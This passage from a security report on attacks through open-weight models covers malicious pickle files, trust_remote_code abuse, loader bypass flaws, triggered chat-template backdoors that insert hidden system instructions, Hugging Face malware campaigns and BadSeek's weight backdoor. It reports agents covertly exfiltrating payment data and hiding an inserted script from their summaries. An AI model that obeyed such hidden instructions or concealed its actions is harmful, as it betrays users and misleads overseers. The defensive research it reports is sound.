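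The simplest mistake is to leave the model server open to the internet. Wiz found DeepSeek's database in minutes with ordinary scanning techniques, and an attacker can search for a company's private model server the same way. Strangers can use an open server's hardware and, if it keeps logs, may be able to read the prompts. A flaw in the inference engine, such as the Ollama bug that exposed a server's memory, increases the risk.

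Criminals are already looking for such systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes opportunistic attackers who use AI to find and break into vulnerable machines, and whose targets include installations of LiteLLM, a widely used router program. Organisations often run LiteLLM themselves to connect their applications to several models. Wu and colleagues cite a flaw in it that could expose the credentials it manages, and *Rewriting the Response Path* mentions an incident in which malicious code entered the LiteLLM package. An intruder can therefore gain the position of a malicious router even when an organisation runs its own model on its own hardware. Self-hosters should put the server behind a login, keep it off the public internet where possible, and take as much care updating the software around the model as they took choosing the model.

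## Inference-time attacks by code that comes with the model

A self-hosted model has no outside operator, but its files still come from a stranger. To load the model, a program on the user's machine reads the settings, builds the layers and fills them with the weights. If the download contains code for any of these steps, that code runs with the user's access to files, passwords and the network. An attack can finish before the model produces its first word, and the model may work normally afterwards.

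The code can arrive in a pickle file, in Python files that the model's publisher asks the user to trust, or in a setup script that the user runs. Flaws in the loading software can also let code run even though the user has refused it.

### How a pickle file runs code

Python reads a pickle file with a small virtual machine, which carries out the file's instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Many instructions create numbers or text. Others import a function by name, or call the function and put its result on the stack. Python returns whatever is on top of the stack at the end as the loaded object.

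Pickle files can contain function calls because some objects are hard to store as plain values, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*. A programmer can specify a function that will rebuild such an object. For example, a machine-learning library might specify one that reads weights from a second file. Python writes the function's name and inputs into the pickle file when it saves the object. When it loads the file, it calls the function without checking whether the function has anything to do with models. An attacker can therefore name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its input.

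Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011, but it has stayed popular because it is convenient. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in about 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered only pickle files together had more than 400 million downloads a month. The share of repositories with pickle files has probably fallen since, because safetensors has become the default, but developers often keep the old pickle file when they add a safetensors version.

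Attackers noticed the opportunity early. A scan of about 760,000 models on Hugging Face found 91 malicious ones, according to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026). Malicious pickle files from this period collected information about the machine, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, which lets an attacker enter commands remotely. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two such files that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. They were compressed in an unusual format, so the scanner apparently did not recognise them as pickle files, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. The data was also broken just after the malicious part, but Python follows the instructions in order, so the attack ran before the error stopped the loading. Both files looked more like trials of the technique than part of a serious campaign.

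Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default, which permits only a short list of functions. It blocks ordinary pickle attacks but also some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them had at least one model that the loader would refuse. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched the restriction off so that their models would load, and people who use flair may not realise that this protection is gone.

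*PickleBall* offers a more flexible restriction. It analyses a library's source code to find which functions its models need, and allows only those. In tests it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. An attacker would have to build the attack from permitted functions, which is harder but may still be possible.

### Python code that the user agrees to trust

When the user enables `trust_remote_code`, the Transformers library downloads and imports the Python files listed in the repository's configuration, which runs them. The library does this before it reads any weights, so the code runs whatever format the weights are in.

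In a January 2026 study, Siddiq and colleagues measured how common such code is on five model-sharing platforms. They counted a repository if it had a tag for custom code or contained files with certain standard names. The safeguards in the table are those they could confirm as of October 2025.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Checks by the platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
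| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | Automated scans of uploads |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | No documented scans |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | No documented scans |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | Maintainers review contributions |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | No documented scans |

The share is small on the large platforms, but it amounts to about 46,000 repositories. On Hugging Face, 64.4% of the custom models generate text, so people who download language models are more likely than others to encounter the setting. None of the platforms fully isolates custom code while a model loads.

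The researchers then looked for weaknesses in the code. They traced which files could run during loading, which reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009, and ran several analysis tools on those. One tool, Bandit, reported at least one problem in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Most of its warnings concerned the use of "assert" statements to check conditions, which looks harmless. Semgrep, which searches for risky patterns, flagged 4.6% of the repositories, mainly for unsafe ways of loading saved objects such as pickle files.

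YARA, a tool that searches for known signs of malware, matched something in about 7% of the Hugging Face repositories. But more than four fifths of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format, and many others were for code that can detect a virtual machine. The study found no clear evidence of malware. This is mildly reassuring about the typical repository, which seems to contain careless rather than hostile code. It is weaker evidence against the presence of determined attackers, who would avoid known signs of malware.

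Siddiq and colleagues read 612 posts, issues and code proposals about the setting or its PyTorch equivalent. Some developers thought that switching it on only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning, which means always loading one fixed version of a repository. Pinning a version the user has read keeps out malicious updates if someone later takes over the author's account, but pinning code that nobody has read only guarantees that the same code runs each time. The study selected discussions by keyword, so it does not show how common these misunderstandings are among all developers.

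An attack in November 2026 used the setting as such warnings describe. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog. A new account published a supposed version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with files that stole credentials. The attacker put the same code in the repository's Python files and two pickle files, and also tried to attack through the chat template. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run stole the agent's own keys and published them on Hugging Face.

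Five hours later the same account published a second model, which contained code but no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The campaign was clumsy, but it shows that an attacker needs only a convincing name, a configuration file and some Python if the user has agreed to run the code.

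### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

A set-up script needs no special file format or loading function, because the user runs it directly. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malware in an imitation of Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, under the account name "Open-OSS". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the malware worked.

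The imitator had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was the instructions, which told users to download the repository and run a batch file on Windows, or a Python script called `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. Many genuine projects have similar instructions, so a user who had just found a new model might well have followed them.

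The Python script first ran decoy code, which created a dummy model and printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files' integrity. This function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored on that site, the attacker could change the attack without touching the repository, and someone who inspected the repository would not have found the final malware.

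On Windows, the command downloaded another script, which requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the next file, and started the malware with the highest privileges. The malware collected saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord accounts and screenshots, then sent them to the attacker. The attack did not work on Linux or macOS, where the script hid the resulting error. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password and key stored on it. Changing only the passwords would not have been enough, because a stolen cookie can give an attacker access to a logged-in account.

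Before Hugging Face removed the repository, it reached the top of the site's list of trending models. After less than 18 hours, it showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, numbers that HiddenLayer considered almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits, and only ten fit neither pattern. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another account that had published six repositories with nearly the same malicious loader.

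The account names are direct evidence only that the likes were fake. But whoever created hundreds of fake accounts had an obvious reason to automate downloads too, since likes and downloads both make a repository look popular. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* treats the 244,000 downloads as a measure of how far the attack spread, which seems to be an overestimate. Even a genuine download infected nobody until a Windows user ran the script, and the number of victims is unknown.

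Five of the six related repositories had "GGUF" in their names. The GGUF format contains no Python code, but a repository can hold a malicious script alongside a GGUF file. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off would not have helped a user who started the script by hand, because the setting only restricts what the library runs.

### When the loading software ignores a refusal

Users who follow the documentation can still be exposed if the software that enforces their settings has a flaw. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has a `trust_remote_code` setting much like the one in Transformers. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several ways a repository could run code even when the user had left this setting off. Language models usually load through other libraries, but the same mistake could occur in any loader that separates a check from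 the action it protects.

Loading a model from the hub involved these steps:

1. Diffusers downloaded the configuration file and checked whether the repository wanted to run custom code. If so, it stopped unless the user had given permission.
2. If the check passed, Diffusers downloaded the rest of the repository.
3. Another part of the library read the configuration again, decided which code to load and ran it without repeating the check.

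An attacker therefore had to make the library find code in the third step that it had not found in the first. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

One method exploited an empty setting. If the user had not named any custom code, the loader converted the missing value into a word and looked for a Python file with that name. The earlier check did not make this conversion, so it did not detect the file. An attacker who added such a file could run any code and still return a working model, so the user had little reason to suspect an attack.

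Another method used the gap between the two downloads. Each download fetched the newest version of the repository, so an attacker could change the configuration after the check and before the second download. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, too short for an attacker to expect to hit it for a particular user. But the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly add and remove the malicious version, and occasionally catch someone downloading the model for the first time.

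Another researcher reported three more variants. In one, the user took a model from one repository and custom code from a second, but Diffusers checked only the first repository's list of files. The other two involved models already on disk. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, loading a local copy skipped the download function and the check inside it, so custom code in the local folder could run without permission. Users who downloaded the files first and loaded them from disk later therefore had less protection than those who loaded them straight from the hub.

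Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, reported the flaws on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face fixed them in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April. The new version moves the check to the function that all custom code must pass through, whether it comes from the hub or from disk, so it repairs the cause rather than each variant separately. Users still have to install the new version, and according to the researchers, Diffusers is installed close to 200,000 times a day.

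Pluto Security discovered a flaw in Transformers, the library most people use for language models, that let a model's configuration file alone start an attack. Transformers can download small packages called kernels, which speed up a model's attention calculations. The library copied every field of the configuration file into its own settings, including a field meant only for internal use that selected the kernel. If an attacker put a repository's name in that field, the library downloaded the repository's Python package and ran it, even with `trust_remote_code` off. The user saw no warning, and the code could be in a different repository from the model.

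Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of affected Transformers versions between August 2025 and March 2026. That figure greatly overstates the exposure, because the attack also required an optional package that had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period. The company replies that the package is common on servers with graphics processors, which often store valuable credentials. This is a fair point about the severity of an attack, but it doesn't increase the number of vulnerable installations. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

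A separate flaw in Transformers 5.2.0 affected the loader for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. The flaw let a malicious repository bypass the user's `trust_remote_code` setting and run code while the model was starting up, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026).

An inference engine that loads only GGUF files and never runs Python from the repository can still have flaws, because it has to interpret sizes, names and settings that a stranger wrote. For example, a flaw in Ollama let a crafted GGUF file expose a server's memory. Such a flaw is an accident, but a file made to exploit it is an inference-time attack. Updating the engine can stop the attack without any change to the file.

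### What safetensors fixes

Safetensors prevents the pickle attack because the format does not include instructions for the loader to run. This is stronger protection than a list of forbidden functions, which works only if someone anticipates the functions an attacker will use. Users who can choose between the two formats should use safetensors.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. The fake Privacy Filter attacked through a script, and the second model in JFrog's investigation had no weights. An attack through the Transformers flaw required only a configuration file, so a model with safetensors weights could also have exploited it. A repository may also contain weights in another format, so users should check that their software loads the safetensors file.

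A GGUF file can carry bytes that play no part in the model. In November 2026 Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker had added a Windows trojan after the last block of weights. The trojan gives an outsider remote control of the computer, but loading the weights does not start it. To get it unpacked, the attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would print the necessary command.

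### What scanners catch and miss

Model scanners look for attacks before the user loads a file. A static scanner lists the functions that a pickle file would import and compares them with a list of forbidden or permitted names. This takes little computation and catches attacks that use well-known dangerous functions. A dynamic scanner loads the model and records attempted actions, such as starting another program. It can detect behaviour that is hard to see in the file, but it takes more computation and has to run the suspicious code somewhere safe.

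Lists of forbidden functions are never complete. Kellas and colleagues demonstrated this with two malicious models that each got past two leading scanners, one by using functions missing from the lists and the other by reaching forbidden functions indirectly. Scanners can also raise false alarms. Hugging Face marked a harmless flair model with over a million downloads as suspicious, and the researchers had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code to confirm it was safe. Few users would do that much work to clear a warning, so some will learn to ignore such warnings.

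Pradhan and colleagues also found a way around scanners that use a list of permitted functions. Such a scanner may permit a function because it belongs to a standard Python module. Their attack replaces the module's contents, so the permitted name leads to malicious code. Checking the name doesn't prevent this unless the scanner also checks that the module is genuine. The attack had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners. It also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which the researchers believe no earlier attack had done. Older methods did worse against the same defences, so an up-to-date scanner still stops many attackers who reuse known techniques.

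Scanners also differ in which files they read. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on their repositories, and none reported anything in the code that could run during loading. The researchers attribute this to the tools' focus on saved model files rather than the Python code around them. A clean result from a pickle scanner is therefore almost no evidence that a set-up script is safe.

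A scan is worth doing because a positive result is a good reason to stop. A negative result mostly rules out attacks that the scanner's makers already knew about, in the file types the scanner reads.

### Loading a model in isolation

The scan may have missed something, so the user can also isolate the model. Code that runs during loading has the same access as the process that loads the model, so giving that process very little access limits the damage. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends a first run in a sandbox, an environment separated from the rest of the system. The sandbox should have no production credentials, no sensitive data, no write access to shared systems and no access to internal servers. Where possible, the user should destroy it afterwards.

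These limits would have interrupted the attacks described above at several points. Without a network connection, the fake Privacy Filter could not have fetched its command or its malware. The credential stealer that JFrog found could have run, but with no real passwords to collect and no way to send data out. Blocking unfamiliar websites would not have stopped it, because it sent its data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a site that a machine that loads models usually has to reach. ThreatRoundup therefore advises letting such machines download from the site but not upload to it.

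Separation matters even more on a server that many other systems trust. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's data-processing machines. Zaban and Shani recount how the intruder then gained wider access to the server, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible for the intrusion, which happened during an evaluation for which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The same lesson applies to loading models, since a process that handles strangers' files should not be able to read credentials for other systems. After the Diffusers flaws became public, Sumo Logic's security chief, Jeremy Powell, also stressed controls on outgoing traffic, separated networks and careful handling of credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass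 Custom Code Safeguard*.

Malicious code can run harmlessly in a sandbox, then attack when the user moves it to an ordinary computer. The malware behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for virtual machines and analysis tools, and an example attack in *ShadowPickle* acts only if it finds no sign of a virtual machine. Such checks also limit dynamic scanners, which usually run files in a sandbox or virtual machine.

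If the model needs no custom Python, it is safer to load a pickle file in the sandbox, save the weights as safetensors and take only the new file out, because that file cannot run the pickle's instructions. Those instructions may still have altered the weights in memory before the conversion, as Sleepy Pickle does, and the safetensors file would then contain the altered weights. If the model needs custom code, someone has to read that code and pin the version they read, or keep the model isolated for as long as it is in use.

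## Inference-time attacks by the chat template

An attacker can use a chat template to add an instruction to the model's input. The model then follows it as it would any other instruction. This attack doesn't require the template to run harmful code on the user's machine, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

In July 2025, Fogel of Pillar Security demonstrated this attack with an altered copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*). The model answered everyday questions normally, but when a request involved HTML, the template added an instruction that made the model put a malicious script in its answer.

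### How the instruction gets into the prompt

Chat models are trained to treat system messages as authoritative. An altered template can insert a system message at the start of the prompt, before any the operator wrote. The chat window still shows only the user's messages and the model's replies.

Fogel and colleagues define the attack as a rule with two branches. Let *T*(*m*) be the prompt that the original template makes from a conversation *m*, and *T*′(*m*) the prompt that the altered template makes from it. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase *t* and a hidden instruction *p*. Then

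*T*′(*m*) = *p* + *T*(*m*) if the user's latest message contains *t*

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*) otherwise

where "*p* +" means putting the instruction at the front as a system message. Capital letters make no difference to the match.

Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the original template, so no number of test questions that lack the trigger will reveal a difference. Printing the finished prompt would expose the hidden instruction only if the conversation contained the trigger.

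The trigger can be something the intended victims tend to write anyway, such as "please answer precisely" for people who ask factual questions, so the attacker does not need to be present to supply it. One template can hold several triggers, each with its own instruction for a different group of users. The change can be easy to miss because it takes fewer than ten lines, while a template may have hundreds, and templates that support tools already contain many legitimate conditions.

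In a 2025 post, Fogel rates models with simple templates as lower risk because inference engines often use their own built-in template for them. Models with extra features usually need a custom template.

### Eighteen models under four conditions

To find out how widely the attack works, Pillar Security and researchers at Fujitsu tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Each model answered questions under four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the trigger phrase. The trigger phrase, a request to answer precisely, might change a model's answers by itself, and this design separates that effect from the effect of the attack.

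In the main test, each condition had 500 factual questions from SQuAD, a public set of reading questions. The hidden instruction asked for answers that were plausible but wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gave this share of correct answers:

| Template | Without the trigger phrase | With the trigger phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Altered | 95.8% | 7.2% |

Across all 18 models, average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the original template and no trigger to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. With only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy changed by only about 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. For example, one model said Tesla's father had originally planned for him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

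A second test used a hidden instruction to include the attacker's web address in the answer. When the instruction was triggered, the models included the address in about 90% of cases if it had to be visible, in 81% if it had to go in a comment that browsers do not display, and in 67% if they had to encode it first. None of them produced the address in the other three conditions.

Larger models followed the hidden instruction more reliably than smaller ones in the same family. With the trigger, accuracy on the factual questions was 19.2% for the 1-billion-weight Llama and 0.2% for the 70-billion-weight one. Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions better are also easier to exploit this way, although they note that their data show only a correlation. Their argument is plausible because the attack relies on instruction-following, which developers train models to do, so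 better training of the same kind is unlikely to remove the problem. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may differ for current ones.

Results were similar in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang because each engine applies the template before inference starts, so the model receives the same altered prompt.

### What happens when an agent uses the model

An agent may act on a hidden instruction before anyone reads its output, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it. Fogel and colleagues tried the attack on two widely used, unmodified agent programs.

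One was browser-use, an agent that operates a web browser, running on an altered copy of Qwen3-14B. Its task was to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was a pair of labels from the payment form. These enter the conversation when the agent reaches the checkout, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. In all four trials, the agent first sent the customer's name, address and fake card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase and reported success. In three trials where the agent only researched products, it sent nothing to the server.

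The other was OpenHands, a coding agent, with a model called CodeScout-14B. When the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", the agent made real improvements but also inserted a link to the attacker's script. It left the link out of its summary. Anyone who later opened the application would run the script. The researchers ran five trials with the trigger and five without, and the files from the untriggered trials were clean. These trials show what the attack can do, but there were too few to estimate reliably how often it would succeed.

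The researchers measured success rates on two benchmarks, with 3,868 runs in total. AgentDojo gives an agent tasks such as banking and travel booking, and automatically checks whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal were achieved. Agent Security Bench (ASB) places a malicious tool among an agent's legitimate ones. The table shows the attack success rate with the altered template.

| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | ASB, not triggered | ASB, triggered | ASB, triggered, with a warning in the prompt |
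| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% | 17.5% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. On ASB, GPT-OSS-20B chose the malicious tool in 17.2% of runs even with the original template, so the attack accounts for only about half of its 33.5% rate.

Qwen3-8B looks much safer than the other models on AgentDojo, so the researchers examined the runs where the attack failed. The model writes long reasoning before it acts. In about 46% of the failures, it reasoned only about the user's task, not the hidden instruction. In another 28% it ran out of tokens before acting, and in 15% it tried to obey the instruction but got the attacker's account number wrong. It rarely refused. The researchers conclude that the low attack success rate is a side effect of how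 the model reasons and does not make it safe.

The hidden instructions for Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B contained a ready-made tool call, while Qwen3-8B had to work out the call itself, so their results are not fully comparable. In the earlier test with the visible web address, Qwen3-8B obeyed every time. One possible defence is for a person or program to read Qwen3-8B's reasoning, because in every successful attack the model wrote that it had seen the hidden instruction and was giving it priority.

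Most of the prompt injection defences included in the two benchmarks had almost no effect on this attack. Marking outside text with special delimiters made no measurable difference on AgentDojo. On ASB, two similar measures left the attack success rate for Mistral-8B at 78.7% and 82.0%. These defences are meant to keep a model from following instructions in documents and tool results, but the altered template puts its instruction in a system message, which the model is supposed to follow.

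The exception was instructional prevention, a defence that adds a warning to the prompt. It cut the attack success rate for Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%. But with the warning in place, the agent completed no legitimate tasks, even when nobody was attacking it.

### Searching public models for altered templates

These experiments did not show whether anyone was using the method outside a laboratory. In February 2026, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) still listed the number of tampered templates in circulation as an open question.

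Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a search for malicious chat templates by the data-analysis company Splunk. In January 2026 Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models. The template is near the start of a GGUF file, so Hodgkinson's program fetched only about the first 20 MB of each. Removing duplicates left around 1,200 distinct entries, and further grouping left roughly 50 templates worth reading. None was malicious. Some embedded templates differed from the ones on their repository pages, but generally only in style or in support for another engine. Hodgkinson judged the attack plausible but not yet in use.

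*Canary*, an undated audit by an anonymous author, reports a different result. It covered about 185,000 GGUF models and found 24 malicious templates. Twenty tried to run code on the user's machine, and four only manipulated the model's answers. One of the four told the model to insert a link and not mention the instruction. That repository's name begins with "test", so it may have been an experiment, and the audit reports no victims. The audit is weak evidence because its author is anonymous, but it is a reason not to treat Splunk's result as proof that the hub was clean.

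### The attacks of November 2026

Clearer evidence came from Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face in November 2026, under the Malspark project. The scan found five malicious repositories among 3.27 million, all with altered templates. They came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, and offered "uncensored" models, meaning versions with the refusals removed. People who want such a model often have to get it from a stranger, because the original developer seldom publishes one.

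Mir2k's two models carried the trojan in their files, behind the weights, and their templates were clean at first. On 26 November, days after the upload, Mir2k replaced both templates. The new templates needed no trigger. In every conversation, they added a system message that told the model to start each reply with a command for PowerShell, a command-line program in Windows. The command would extract the trojan from the model file and run it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take over the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

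The trojan could start only if the user ran the model with the new template, the model printed the command correctly, and the user copied it into PowerShell. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November has the trojan on disk but not the template that would make the model print the command. Adding the template later may have helped Mir2k pass early inspection.

The timdedid account targeted agents. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system directive ordering an agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The script could run only if the user had connected the model to such an agent rather than an ordinary chat program, the model obeyed, and the agent had permission to run the command. A model this small may not have obeyed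 reliably. The smallest model that Fogel and colleagues tested, with 1 billion weights, included the visible web address in only 39% of triggered trials. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Both campaigns were cruder than the laboratory version. Mir2k's models displayed the attack at the top of every reply, and "What is" is so common that timdedid's trigger would have fired constantly. An attack with a rarer trigger and a subtler instruction would be harder to notice. The scan's count of five malicious repositories therefore includes only those it could recognise, and there may have been others.

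Of the 2,428 downloads by 27 November, 1,946 were of Mir2k's models. Düzgün's report presents the total as more than 2,400 victims in its title, although the text acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) criticises the title for this and notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected. One person can download a file several times, and many people who downloaded the models may never have run the command or used an agent.

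### Why sandboxing the template engine does not stop this

Earlier attacks through templates tried to run code. A Jinja2 template can reach Python's functions, and through them the operating system, if the program that processes it sets no limits. JFrog describes a 2024 flaw of this kind in llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python. Developers fixed it in version 0.2.72. CERT/CC warns of the same mistake in the SGLang engine, which processed some templates without Jinja2's sandbox. A malicious GGUF file could therefore run commands on the server once a certain type of request arrived.

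The sandbox is the right remedy for those flaws because it keeps the template away from the operating system. But a template can insert a hidden instruction without access to the operating system. It only has to read a message, check a condition and write some text, as legitimate templates do. The harm occurs when the model acts on that text. A sandbox strict enough to forbid conditions or added system messages would also break many legitimate templates. The attack worked equally well in llama.cpp, whose template engine does not use Python.

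Scanners that look for dangerous code have the same gap. For example, a scanning rule from Palo Alto Networks treats GGUF templates as a risk when a program processes them outside a sandbox. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face to test its scanners. The site checked for known malware, unsafe pickle files and other dangerous content, and raised no warning. The researchers then removed the models.

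Filters on the user's messages miss the malicious instruction because the template adds it after the filter has run. Isolating the model is more useful because it limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but it does not protect someone who uses a false answer or tampered code outside the isolated machine.

### Comparing or replacing the template

Defenders benefit from the template being readable text. Quantisation changes the weights but gives no reason to change the template, so a user can extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the developer's original. An added condition shows up as extra lines. Fogel and colleagues have published a tool that extracts and compares the templates of any two GGUF files.

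Anyone checking a chat template has to read it from the file that will run. Fogel found in 2025 that a Hugging Face page displayed only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the smaller version that most people download, so a user who checked the template on the website would not see the altered one.

A difference between two templates does not prove an attack, because packagers adapt templates to other engines and companies add their own system prompts. Fogel and colleagues wrote a protective template that marks the user's text as untrusted. Together with a safety-minded system prompt, it raised seven models' refusal rate for malicious requests by about 12 percentage points. A strict comparison would flag that template too, and the researchers think such false alarms make comparison impractical at scale.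 But someone deciding whether to trust one model can easily read a few changed lines.

A chat template is suspicious if it contains a condition that searches the user's message for particular words, followed by new text in a system message. Hubs could scan for this combination automatically. According to Fogel and colleagues, a simple scanner of this kind would have caught the files they altered, but an attacker who expected it could encode the trigger or spread the logic across the template.

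For some models, such as Kimi K3, there is no original template to compare against. Users of GrEarl's smaller version of the model have to read its template or trust the people who wrote and patched it.

Replacing the embedded template is often simpler than checking whether it is safe. Users of llama.cpp can load a template from a separate file, which keeps the embedded one from running. ThreatRoundup advises teams to do this with a template they have reviewed. The replacement must fit the model and should come from the developer's own repository.

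This removes only the hidden instruction. A trojan at the end of the file would still be there, although the model would no longer be told to print the command that unpacks it. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild a GGUF file without the extra data, but the weights stay the same, so neither measure would remove a backdoor in them. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was two days old at the time, and recommends reading its code and running it in isolation.

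One inspection is not enough if the file can change later. A user who approved one of Mir2k's models before 26 November and then fetched the update would have received a different template. KIberblick suggests recording the checksum of the approved file, giving everyone in the team that exact copy, and inspecting each new version.

### What the platforms check

Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that the problem concerned how its website displays templates and was not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but would keep the matter in mind for later versions. The company behind LM Studio, a popular program for running models on personal computers, answered on 20 June that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading ones they can trust. In their 2026 paper, Fogel and colleagues report that neither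 company had committed to a fix.

LM Studio has a point in leaving review to users, because it cannot vouch for every model its program can open. But in 2025 its model search did not show chat templates, so users could not review them there.

Hugging Face has since expanded its malware scanning. Cisco announced that it would scan every public file on the site with an updated version of the antivirus program ClamAV. Carreira and Quintero, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, describe continuous checks of more than 2.2 million public repositories against VirusTotal's malware database. These changes should help against files that contain known malicious programs. But an instruction in plain English, or in French in Mir2k's case, is not a program and has no reason to be in a malware database. KIberblick noted in November 2026 that, according to Hugging Face's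 documentation, its malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many GGUF models are larger.

After the attacks became public, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). This did not delete the copies people had already downloaded. A day later, KIberblick found that Ollama's public library still offered one of the timdedid models, with a checksum that matched the malicious file and a counter showing 173 downloads.

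## Embedded attacks in the weights

Someone could find and read the instruction in a poisoned chat template. BadSeek, the coding model that Shankar trained in early 2025, acts on a similar instruction that appears in no file in the download. Shankar started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, kept its tokenizer and code, and changed only weights in its first layer.

### How BadSeek follows an instruction nobody gave

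The layers of a language model work in sequence. The first layer receives the prompt as lists of numbers, one for each token, and turns them into new lists called the hidden state. Each later layer works on the output of the one before it, which *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* compares to a game of telephone.

Shankar paired ordinary system prompts with versions that included a hidden instruction. Running the second versions through the original first layer produced the hidden states that the instruction would cause. Shankar then trained the first layer to produce those hidden states from the ordinary prompts. If *s* is an ordinary system prompt, *p* the hidden instruction, *L* the original first layer and *L*′ the altered one, the aim is

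*L*′(*s*) ≈ *L*(*s* + *p*)

where "*s* + *p*" means the system prompt with the instruction included. The later layers are unchanged, so they respond as they would if the operator had written the instruction. Printing the finished prompt, which can expose an altered chat template, reveals nothing here, because *p* has an effect only inside the model.

The training took fewer than 100 example system prompts and 30 minutes on one Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. Shankar needed no examples of malicious code because the original model could already write a script tag when told to.

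In the first demonstration, BadSeek wrote web pages that loaded a script from Shankar's domain. In the second, it checked emails for phishing and confidently classified every message from that domain as safe, however malicious. A company that filtered its mail with such a model would let the attacker's messages through.

The post shows examples but doesn't measure how often the backdoor works. BadSeek would reveal its hidden instruction if a user asked for its instructions. Shankar thinks, but doesn't demonstrate, that an attacker could easily train the model to hide the instruction, and could build a reasoning model whose written reasoning looks harmless but whose output is still malicious.

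### How training creates a condition

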